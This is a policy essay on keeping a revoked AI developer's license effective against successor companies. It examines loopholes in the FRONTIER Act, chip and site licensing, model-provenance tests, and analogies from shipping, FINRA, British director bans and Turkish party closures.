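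A developer's duties under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depend on its size. The act defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as an entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained one or started to. It also defines two classes of larger developers, each with a threshold for revenue and another for spending on AI development. To fall into a class, a developer must pass both thresholds over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates.

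| Class | Gross revenues | AI development spending | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed checker |

Counting affiliates is a sensible defense against a company that splits itself up. Suppose a developer has earned $200 million and spent $3 billion over three years, and its owner founds a second company. If the second company is an affiliate, those totals count toward its own, and it becomes a large developer on the first day of the month after it begins training a frontier model.

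A successor that is not an affiliate starts with its spending and revenue totals at zero. For example, a company might open on January 1, spend $100 million a month on AI and earn $10 million a month. It would pass the revenue threshold in June and reach $1 billion of spending at the end of October, so it would become a large developer on November 1. It would then have 90 days, until January 30, to publish its framework and hire an auditor. It could therefore train frontier models for almost 13 months before it had to do either.

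An institute funded entirely by a government may never qualify, because it must meet thresholds for both revenue and spending. One that spends $20 billion on AI and sells nothing is not even a large developer. The bill's definitions do not define gross revenues, so someone could argue that a ministry's payments for research count as revenue. A grant with no contract attached probably would not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on spending.

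Whether the second company counts as an affiliate depends on a badly drafted definition. An affiliate is an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, in each case "through an intermediary". Two companies that a state holds through one ministry may fit. Read literally, however, the definition omits a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. That is almost certainly a drafting error, but a state's lawyers would find it. The definition is also in the present tense, so the revenue and spending of a company that has closed probably do not count. A government could dissolve the old developer and found the successor the next day, with revenue and spending counted from zero.

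The definition of a frontier model covers successors better. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training to adjust an existing model. If a successor copies a revoked developer's weights and fine-tunes them, the computing used to train the original therefore counts toward the threshold, whoever paid for it. But if the successor only runs the copied model, it has trained nothing and does not appear to be a frontier developer.

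The bill also limits how the government could respond to evasion. Officials may raise the thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also does not include risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

The bill regulates companies under American law, and nobody wrote it with a hostile ministry in mind. Its revenue threshold spares universities and young firms from expensive audits. Treaty drafters would create a problem if they borrowed the bill's thresholds because they were already written.

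The bill's prospects this year are poor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. The next day Brett Guthrie, who chairs the main committee, declined to promise a date for a vote and said it might not come until next year (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026).

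Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that Trahan and Obernolte have since released a revised outline, which would require outside evaluations of frontier developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. An institute without revenue would fall outside that version too. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bill because unfinished bills lapse with the old Congress.

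### Cost, breadth and innocent affiliates

Exporters object to the work that ownership rules create. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* describes "eye-popping obligations" to investigate who owns a customer. The Bureau conceded that this takes longer than checking a name, especially when the owners are private companies, and that the government's screening list would no longer include everyone under restriction. But it said exporters should already be doing the same research for the Treasury's rule, and that commercial services sell the results.

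The reply is reasonable but incomplete. The Affiliates Rule combines owners from different lists where the Treasury generally does not, so an exporter cannot just reuse the Treasury answer. The Bureau expected the suspension to save only 245 license applications in a year, but that number leaves out the hours companies spend finding out that they do not need a license. An AI regime would impose far less of this work, because only a handful of customers buy enough computing power to train a frontier model, and a chip supplier could investigate each of them properly.

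Critics can also object that a broad rule punishes companies for who their shareholders are. The Bureau accepted part of this argument when it set the rule's limits. It left out the owners of shipments it had been unable to verify, because their affiliates might have done nothing suspicious. It also protected subsidiaries of unlisted companies that share a listed address, which may belong to an agent who registers hundreds of firms.

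A company that falls under the rule anyway can ask for an exclusion. The Bureau expected about 30 such requests a year, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that it had granted none when it issued the rule. Getting one could be hard, because the committee that runs the Entity List adds a company by majority vote but changes an existing entry only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep an innocent affiliate under restriction. An international regime should let a majority clear a company as well as restrict it, because a unanimity rule would let any member keep a rival's company restricted out of spite.

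Notifying companies before restricting them, as in the related-person procedure, would protect innocent ones better than an appeal afterward. The case for notice is strongest when the affiliate is an established laboratory with its own license. Inspectors know what it was doing before the revocation, so it can continue under closer inspection while the regulator decides. A laboratory that appeared only after the revocation has no such record and should wait. Since waiting could ruin an honest startup, the regulator should have a deadline, perhaps 60 days, but it should pause while the state withholds a record the regulator has requested.

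## Licenses that bind data centers, chips and model weights

Registering a new company can take as little as a day, but building a data center takes far longer. If a license and its revocation attach to the building and the machines, whoever takes them over inherits their status, and the regulator does not have to prove that the new occupant is a successor. Merchant shipping has similarly given ships permanent identities for three decades.

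### The number on the hull

Large merchant ships carry an identification number under a scheme of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Under IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026), a letter to member governments, the number stays with a ship for life, even if its flag, name, owner or type changes. No other ship receives a deleted number. According to IMO, the scheme became compulsory in January 1996 for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300. The number appears on the ship's certificates and permanently on its hull. IMO lists preventing fraud as one of its aims in the resolution behind the scheme.

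Shipping companies have numbers too, but these are less permanent. When two companies merge, the survivor keeps its number and the registry freezes the other company's number. If the merger creates a new legal entity, that entity gets a new number. A shipping business can therefore change its number while its ships keep theirs, and a license that binds only a firm has the same weakness.

A ship's permission to sail depends on certificates from the country whose flag it flies, not on the number. That flag state can also ask the registry to correct the ship's entry or remove the ship from its list. An AI regime would have to go further by attaching the revocation to the permanent number and preventing the state where the data center stands from changing that entry alone.

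### What makes it the same data center

Applicants for a new ship number are asked for the builder, the date the keel was laid, the engines and any former name. A new owner cannot change most of these facts. For a data center, the closest equivalents are the site, the power supply and an inventory of the chips.

The site is the hardest part of a data center to replace, and a large grid connection is almost as hard. Operators replace the chips every few years and can move them by truck, so a regulator should record the status of the site and of each chip separately. Chips that leave a revoked site would stay blocked wherever they went, and the site's revocation would cover any new chips installed there. A licensed data center that bought 50 of the blocked chips would have to get them cleared, but it would keep its own license.

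Inspectors could check part of the inventory remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that times how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server in a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometers from the server. Several servers can narrow down the location. Each chip signs its answers with its own secret key, so the method works only if the owner cannot extract that key.

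Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect such measurements to be accurate only to the country level in most cases, but much more precise if the server is close to the chips. They also suggest that a data center's chips could prove they are all still connected to one another, which would show that nobody had moved any of them away from the rest.

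The revocation should forbid only frontier work at the site, so that it does not penalize an honest buyer. The buyer could host websites or run weather models from the first day, and would need a new license only to train a frontier model there.

### Chips that need a new key

A site's status is only an entry in a register unless something enforces it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a form of licensing in which the chips themselves would do so. A license here is a small digital file that unlocks a set amount of computation, and it works in four steps:

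1. The licensing authority signs the file with a secret key. Each chip holds a matching public key, which lets it recognize a genuine signature.
2. The file names the chip it is for by an ID number that nobody can alter after manufacture, so one license cannot unlock a second chip.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work done. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, are one suitable measure.
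4. When the licensed amount runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until it receives a new file.

Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But research on licensing AI chips was still at an early stage in 2025, and preventing an owner from tampering with the meter is much harder than selling an upgrade to a willing customer.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, in which a second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and check everything that goes in or out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. Licenses would run for a limited time, and the authority would revoke one by declining to renew it. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because its owner could block a shutdown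 signal but could not forge a renewal.

A time limit also gives the regulator a date by which the work must end, which a license for a set amount of computation lacks because the owner may use it slowly. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval for compulsory software updates. If licenses also lasted three months and were revoked at a random point in the cycle, the machines would keep working for another six weeks or so on average and three months at most. Weekly licenses would shorten this delay, but a failure at the licensing authority could then shut down lawful data centers within days.

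Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share the authority, with the chips requiring a signature from any one of them, from a majority, or from all. If one signature were enough, the state backing a revoked developer could provide it. If every government had to sign, each could close its rivals' data centers by refusing. Requiring a majority is the most sensible choice, although a large bloc could still abuse it. The chips could limit the harm by always permitting a basic set of safe tasks, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset.

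### Whose name is on the license

Chip licensing alone does not prevent renaming. In one of Petrie and colleagues' examples, the authority grants a license for very large training runs if the developer has passed an audit. If the authority revokes Company A's permission and stops sending it renewals, Company B could take over the same 30,000 chips, pass its own audit and apply for a license. The chips would not prevent this, because they check the signature and the ID number, and both would be genuine.

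The authority has to tie its refusal to the 30,000 ID numbers or to the site. Company B's application would then fail automatically, and the company would have to show why the authority should clear the machines. The table shows whether a revocation would still apply in five situations, depending on what the authority recorded.

| What the new company does | Revocation tied to the operator | Tied to the chips | Tied to the site |
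|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the data center as it stands | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moves the old chips to another building | No | Yes | No |
| Puts new chips in the old building | No | No | Yes |
| Rents licensed machines elsewhere | No | No | No |
| Builds a new site with chips that need no key | No | No | No |

Recording both the chips and the site covers the first three situations, which are also the cheapest and quickest for the state to handle. Such a rule would apply from the first day to a company that, like Aivres, changed its name but not its premises.

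### Rented machines, new sites and seizure

Renting computing power is the easiest way for a successor to get around a license that binds data centers or chips. INF Tech needed neither a building nor an import permit for the chips it used in Jakarta. A foreign data center that rented to a successor would have its own valid license, and its chips would have valid keys. The owner could refuse to serve the revoked developer, but it would still face the original problem of recognizing the developer's successor among its customers.

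A better rule would require a separate license for each very large training run, wherever it took place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could block certain runs until an authority had signed for each one. The applicant would have to state which model it was starting from, and the regulator could then ask whether that model belonged to a developer whose license had been revoked. Spreading training over several data centers would make the size of a run harder to establish. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to cause more trouble for rules about how many chips may be connected than for chip licensing.

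If the state builds a new site, the rebuild time includes construction. This delay disappears if a suitable site already existed when the regime revoked the license. A state with several large data centers could move the work to another one. Training a frontier model there without a license would break the rules, but inspectors would have to know what the site was running to detect the violation.

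Chip licensing works best while a few companies control the supply. O'Gara and colleagues point out that TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and both rely on equipment from firms such as ASML, mostly in countries allied with the United States. These companies could add a lock to every chip they sell, but chips sold before the locks existed would not have them. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the lock out, and Sugon has already moved toward Chinese processors. A regime that relied on locked chips would therefore have the least control over China, one of the few countries with frontier developers.

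Seizure is the hardest test for the locks. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who would avoid being caught tampering from those who would spend heavily on tampering and not care who found out. A government that has openly taken over a data center belongs to the second group. Petrie and colleagues want their enclosure to withstand tampering even by states, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Even so, everyone would know that an open seizure had happened, and any lock that held for a few months would give other governments time to respond.

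### How falling computing needs weaken the rule

A license for large data centers also weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A facility rule with the 10^26 threshold used in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act would have missed those models.

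Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast these needs are falling. They combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score C for each model and related it to the number of training operations F:

C = k log F + b

k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, F can shrink by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year without changing C.

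Suppose training a model took 10^26 operations when the regime revoked its developer's license. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, training an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The table converts these figures into the number of chips needed to finish training in 90 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The other two columns use the estimates that Ho and colleagues got from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 alone.

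| Time since revocation | Fourfold yearly gain | Sixfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 32,000 chips | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 5,400 | 1,600 |
| 2 years | 2,000 | 900 | 80 |
| 3 years | 500 | 150 | 4 |

The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families, Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year, and they are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. It is hard to believe that four chips could train a model as good as today's best in 2029. Even the central estimate of 150 chips is troubling, because that many would fit in a university building and would not need an unusual power supply.

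If a regulator lowered the threshold every year to keep up, after three years it would be inspecting hundreds or thousands of sites that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a successor would be much harder to find among them.

Some readers drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, called it really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If dangerous abilities appear only in models of that size, the threshold would have missed less than it seems. But he estimated that recent improvements could cut the figure by a factor of three, which would bring an equally capable model down to the threshold.

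Facility rules could still keep a successor behind the leading developers. Better methods also help licensed companies, which have far more chips, so a program limited to 900 chips would fall steadily further behind. That gap matters if the concern is military advantage. It helps less if the revoked model was itself dangerous, since the successor would only have to match a model that already existed.

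A successor that has the old weights can improve them without repeating the original training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes gains of this sort to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, so no limit on the first stage would have prevented them.

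### Testing whether two models share an origin

A license could also bind the weights, so that revoking it would cover every copy of a model and everything developed from it. Weights have no physical surface to mark with an identification number, but they keep traces of how they were made, and statisticians can test for these.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare the weights of two models directly in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of processing units, and which unit ends up doing which job depends on those random numbers. If someone copies the model and trains it further, the units mostly stay in the same order. Two models with separate random starts will have their units in unrelated orders, even if they were trained on the same data.

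In the main version of the test, a program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If every unit matches the one in the same position in the other model, the models almost certainly share an origin. The program measures how closely the two orders agree and calculates a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance. The p-value is exact as long as the first model was trained in an ordinary way, whatever data either model learned from.

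Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 possible pairs of 21 public models. It identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third as many as in its original training. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 despite its new name.

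The test found all 69 related pairs, but most of them come from the same dozen adaptations of Llama 2, so they are much weaker evidence than 69 separate cases would be. The models were also public, and nobody had tried to disguise them. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for suspect models that may have been disguised or whose design differs from the original. It gives no exact p-value, but its results were close to zero for every related pair and were spread as chance would predict across 141 unrelated pairs.

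The regulator would need both sets of weights. A revoked developer has no reason to hand over its own weights, so the license should require it to deposit a dated copy before any dispute begins. That copy would attract thieves, so it could be kept in a sealed device of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose, which could run the comparison and report only the result.

### When inspectors can only ask questions

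A defense ministry might let inspectors query a model but refuse to show them its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model predicts texts from late in its training slightly better than texts from early on. The tester takes a sample of the original model's training texts and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. If its predictions improve with a text's place in the original training order, the suspect model very probably derives from the original. Because that order was random, an unrelated model's predictions should show no such pattern.

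Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 adapted versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower. A regulator who required a p-value that low would have missed the other six, up to 15 percent of the total. The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than a frontier model, so the miss rate could be quite different for the models a licensing regime would cover.

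A strict standard is still worthwhile because a regulator would run the test many times. If it checked 200 unrelated models and accepted any p-value below one in a thousand, it would have an 18 percent chance of wrongly accusing at least one laboratory. With a threshold of one in 100 million, the chance would be about one in 500,000.

This test requires the order of the original training data, which the developer would also have to deposit. Inspectors must see or estimate the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to words. If they have only text the model wrote, they can sometimes reach a verdict from a few hundred tokens using a method from Kuditipudi and colleagues, but this requires repeating the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order. Repeating even 1 percent of a frontier training run would be expensive.

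Other tests require less. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs no training data and checks whether a suspect model's answers are closer to those of its supposed parent than to those of unrelated models. *Stemma* (2026) requires full access to the original model but only written answers from the suspect. Both are attractive for a first check, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. *Stemma* also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to avoid detection, which a regulator could not assume about a successor. Similar answers should lead to an inspection of the weights but not be enough for a finding.

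### What a match would prove

Two models do not arrive at the same arrangement of thousands of units by accident, so a match between their weights would show that they share an origin. That would settle the case that corporate and labor law handle worst, in which an institute receives a developer's weights but none of its staff. It would also refute a military laboratory's claim to have reached the same results independently.

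The match would not show who copied the weights, or when. If the developer had published them before the revocation, anyone could have used them lawfully, so a match would not be evidence of succession. The two models might also both derive from a third, such as one of Meta's Llama models, so the regulator should test the suspect against the likely public ancestors too. If the weights were never public, the laboratory might reply that it had bought them from a thief. That could affect the penalty, but the laboratory would still be using a model whose license had been revoked.

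A negative result also cannot rule out that a new laboratory is a successor. The old developer's researchers could train another model there from a random start, and the test would correctly show that the weights were unrelated, even though the laboratory would be a successor because of its people.

Distilled models are harder to judge. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate an existing model's answers, and it can acquire much of that model's ability without receiving any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent because the new one started from its own random weights. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of efficiency gains because the training computation for the new model does not include that for the older one. A successor that distilled the revoked model might therefore need fewer chips than the table above suggests.

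The regulator could not treat every distilled model as a continuation of the model whose answers it was trained on. A separate company might have bought those answers from the developer while the license was valid. The date and source of the answers therefore matter more than how closely the models resemble each other. If a laboratory obtained the answers after the revocation, someone must have kept the revoked model running, which was itself forbidden. To establish this, the regulator needs records of what the new model was trained on, and a license for large training runs should require developers to keep them.

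## Licenses that bind people

If a revoked developer's researchers train a new model from scratch, comparing weights will not link it to the old one. The link is the researchers themselves, as it was in Iran, where Mohsen Fakhrizadeh held a leading post in all five organizations that investigators traced. A regime could attach a revocation to people by licensing researchers individually, barring the leaders of a revoked developer from posts at licensed ones, or counting former staff as evidence that a new organization is a successor.

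Individual licenses would work like those of doctors and pilots, and nobody could design or run a frontier training run without one. On their own, they would do little against renaming. If a developer lost its license because its managers had lied to inspectors, most of its researchers would have done nothing wrong, so they would keep their personal licenses and could immediately take them to a new laboratory. Another weakness is that the state issuing the licenses might also be the one backing the developer. Individual licenses would be useful mainly because they would create a register of who does frontier research and where, which the other two designs need.

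### How quickly a team can move

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported on Monday that Microsoft had hired him and that nearly 600 employees had threatened to follow him unless the board resigned and brought him back. That night the number reached 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In their letter, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft*, the employees said that Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a position at a new subsidiary.

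The staff never carried out the threat, because OpenAI reinstated Altman a few days later. Fewer than 97 percent would probably have left, since signing a letter is easier than resigning and the signatories were trying to change the board's mind. Still, after one weekend of preparation, a frontier developer nearly continued its work inside another company. Microsoft owned the data centers where OpenAI trained its models, so the team would not have had to wait for hardware.

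Four months later Microsoft did take over a team, hiring almost everyone at Inflection, the startup behind the chatbot Pi, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. The hires included two of the three founders, one of whom, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI. Microsoft did not buy the company, but it paid for a license to Inflection's intellectual property and a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and kept its products, though some of its former employees had to help their replacements run them. An investigator who read only the company register would have concluded that Inflection was still in business and had transferred nothing.

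The Authority can review a deal when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and British law defines an enterprise by its activities rather than its legal form. Microsoft argued that it had only recruited on the open labor market. It said that each employee had decided separately whether to resign, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that the offers did not depend on how many people accepted. The Authority asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, and whether it gained more because those people and assets had already worked together. It found that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise. It reasoned that AI products go out of date quickly, so the team that keeps developing them is the core of the business, and that a team with the right know-how may count as an enterprise without any other assets. It cleared the deal because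 Pi had too few users to matter much to competition.

This test suits a licensing regime better than the American labor rule, which depends on whether a majority of the new workforce came from the old employer. An institute that hires 40 colleagues from one laboratory may have acquired part of a developer, which it would not have done by hiring 40 researchers from 40 laboratories. But the Authority took five and a half months to decide, even though it had a public announcement to start from and could demand internal documents from both companies. A regulator dealing with an unwilling ministry would probably take longer.

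### Counting former staff

Since 1998, American financial regulators have put extra duties on some brokerages because of where their staff used to work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokerages, can expel a firm for dishonest selling, but its brokers may then find jobs together at another firm and sell in the same way. FINRA's *Tape Recording of Registered Persons by Certain Firms*, usually called the Taping Rule, imposes these duties once a brokerage employs enough people who worked for such "disciplined firms" in the last three years.

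| Registered staff at the brokerage | Threshold | Fewest former staff that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 40 percent | 2 to 4, depending on size |
| 10 to 19 | Four people | 4 |
| 20 or more | 20 percent | 4 at a firm of 20, 20 at a firm of 100 |

Four people are enough to meet the threshold at any brokerage with 8 to 20 registered staff. People from different disciplined firms count toward the same total. Someone who spent 90 days or less at such firms does not count unless a regulator has found them in violation of certain rules within the past five years.

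A brokerage that reaches its threshold has 60 days to begin recording all telephone calls between its registered staff and their existing and potential customers. It must review the recordings, keep them for at least three years and report to FINRA every quarter. Joseph Stone Capital came under the rule in September 2021 and later agreed to pay $35,000 because its procedures were inadequate, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Joseph Stone Capital for failing to comply with Taping Rule*. A fine of that size would not matter to a state, but the duties are a good model because the brokerage stays open while its regulator can listen to the calls.

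FINRA can use a lower threshold than labor law because it imposes milder requirements on firms that reach it. In the earlier example, a state program hires 200 of the 600 researchers from a developer whose license was revoked. If the program has 1,000 people, those researchers make up 20 percent of it, which would meet FINRA's threshold but is far short of a majority. A license regime could apply its milder conditions, such as inspections, at that level.

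A ministry could still place the 200 in a large institute, where they would be a small share of the staff. FINRA avoids part of this problem by counting only registered staff, which excludes clerks and cleaners. An AI regulator should count only people who work on frontier training and also check what share of the old developer's senior staff moved.

One provision of the Taping Rule would not work well for AI licenses. A brokerage that reaches the threshold for the first time can avoid the duties by cutting its staff below the threshold within 30 days, if it does not rehire the same people for 180 days. This is fair to a firm that miscounted, but an AI researcher can explain a training method to new colleagues in an afternoon, and they will still know it after the researcher is dismissed.

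Any count also requires an honest list of names. FINRA publishes its list of disciplined firms, and brokers have to register, so a brokerage can check a job applicant's history. An AI license could require each developer to file a dated list of its research staff, which the regulator would compare with a new laboratory's list. Israel has killed many of the scientists in Iran's military research organization, so defense ministries would have a serious reason to refuse to let a foreign office hold the names of their best AI researchers. Cryptographic methods let two parties count the names their lists have in common without revealing the rest. These methods would protect the names but would not show whether the new laboratory had left some off.

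### Barring the leaders

Under Britain's Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court that finds a director of an insolvent company unfit must disqualify that person for between two and fifteen years. During that time, the person may not take part in forming, promoting or managing any company, even indirectly, without a court's permission. Someone who ignores the ban can go to prison for up to two years and may have to pay the new company's debts. Courts can also disqualify "shadow" directors, who hold no title but whose instructions the board usually follows. A government minister who runs an AI developer without holding a post there would fit that description, although a British court would have trouble enforcing the order.

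A separate British rule bars the recent directors of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation from running another business under the same or a similar name for five years, with some exceptions. It is meant to stop them from trading on the reputation of a company that left its creditors unpaid. It does not restrict a developer that wants to drop its old name.

Turkey's constitution goes further. Article 69, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Turkey 1982 (rev. 2017)*, bars anyone from founding a permanently dissolved political party again under another name. It also bars members whose acts or statements caused the dissolution from founding, joining, directing or supervising any other party for five years. A treaty drafter might write similar rules for a developer whose license has been revoked, and Turkey's courts have applied these rules often enough to show how they work.

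The comparison is only about mechanics. A political party is not a dangerous technology, and many of the closures were unjust. Özbudun (2010), in *Party prohibition cases*, counts Turkey's rules and practices on banning parties among the most important "democracy deficits" in its political system. In most of the cases he discusses, the parties' return was good for Turkish democracy.

### Parties that came back

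Turkey's Constitutional Court had closed 26 parties by March 2021, according to Bianet's *History of party closures in Turkey*. When it closed the Islamist Welfare Party in January 1998, it barred six politicians from politics, including the former prime minister Necmettin Erbakan. About 150 of the party's former members of parliament joined the new Virtue Party, which won 111 seats in 1999. The court closed Virtue in June 2001 and barred five people. One group of its members founded the Felicity Party in July, and another founded the Justice and Development Party, which has governed Turkey since 2002.

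Pro-Kurdish parties learned to prepare. Their members often founded the next party while the last one was still on trial.

| Party closed | Date | Successor | Time to found the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Labor Party | July 1993 | Democracy Party | None, founded in case of closure |
| Democracy Party | June 1994 | People's Democracy Party (HADEP) | None, founded five weeks earlier |
| Virtue Party | June 2001 | Felicity Party | Less than six weeks |
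| HADEP | March 2003 | Democratic People's Party | None, founded years earlier |

Middle East Eye describes Turkey's pro-Kurdish parties as often reconstituted versions of each other, with many of the same people in each. The ban on refounding should have prevented this, but in practice it has sometimes been enforced only as a check on the new party's name. In December 2023 the Court of Cassation, where prosecutors keep the register of parties, objected that the abbreviation HEDEP was too close to that of the banned HADEP. Duvar English's *Turkey's pro-Kurdish HEDEP changes abbreviation upon top court's demand* reports that the party changed its abbreviation to DEM but kept its full name. Its spokesperson promised to continue "with new names and new meanings."

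The bars on individuals failed mainly because they covered so few of the people who mattered. The court barred 46 people when it closed HADEP, a party with branches in 47 cities. At least 19 of them had held executive posts in just two provincial branches, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Kılıçgedik and Others v. Turkey* (2010). Barring more people would have made a difference. When prosecutors later tried to close another pro-Kurdish party and bar 687 of its politicians, SWP, a German research institute, expected the loss of so many people to be a dramatic blow to the movement.

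A frontier developer might suffer more than a political party from losing a few dozen people. A party keeps its voters when its leaders go, and plenty of members can give speeches, but few people have directed a very large training run. To have that effect, a bar would have to cover the developer's technical leaders, who may have had no part in whatever led to the revocation. Barring only the chief executive and the board would be easier to justify but would slow the work less.

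### Fault and the right to work

Barring people because of where they worked punishes some who did nothing wrong. The European Court of Human Rights objected to this in four cases about politicians whom Turkey barred after closing the Virtue Party. *Cases of Kavakci, Silay, Ilicak and Sobaci against Turkey* (2010), from the Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments, summarizes the reasoning. The Court found the bars disproportionate, even though they lasted only five years, because Turkish law did not distinguish between members by how involved they were, and because the party's chair and deputy chair were not penalized although their situation was comparable.

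A regime could meet most of this objection by barring only the people who made or concealed the decision that led to the revocation. It would have to make a finding about each person and allow an appeal to judges outside the regulator. If a developer lost its license because it hid a dangerous test result, the bar would cover the managers who ordered the concealment and the safety chief who signed the report, but not the engineers who ran the test and reported the result honestly. An engineer who told inspectors about it should be free to work anywhere.

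A five-year bar has a much greater effect in AI than in politics, because someone who last trained a frontier model in 2021 would have little to offer a laboratory now. A bar of two or three years would probably remove most of a technical leader's advantage. Managers' skills go out of date more slowly, and a longer bar for serious deception would be reasonable, with the option, as in Britain, of asking a court for permission to return early.

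Counting former staff can also deprive people of jobs, even though it bars no one. A laboratory that wants to stay under 20 percent has a reason to turn away applicants from the revoked developer, and those applicants have no decision to appeal. The Taping Rule even allows a brokerage to dismiss people to escape its duties. In AI, the harm should be limited as long as former staff can spread out across developers. A licensed developer with 1,000 frontier researchers could hire 249 of them and stay just under the threshold, because each hire also adds to its total staff. In a country with only one frontier developer, however, the ministry may be the only other place for them to work.

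### A state that keeps the team together

Barring a person from AI work is effective only if someone checks where that person works. This was easier with barred Turkish politicians, who had to appear in public to win votes, and with British company directors, whose names go into a public register. A military researcher may publish nothing for years. If a defense ministry hires a barred researcher and classifies its staff list, the state that should enforce the bar is breaking it. Foreign regulators might notice that a well-known scientist no longer attends conferences, which is a reason to ask questions but only weak evidence of a violation.

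A state can also stop people from leaving. Chinese regulations that took effect on September 15, 2026, allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security," according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who engage in illegal activities abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that officials could define these offenses vaguely and change them at will.

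Leading specialists at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel restrictions since the beginning of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Officials have since told some executives that their spouses and children also need permission to travel, even for short trips. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), which covers the same report, notes that China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies.

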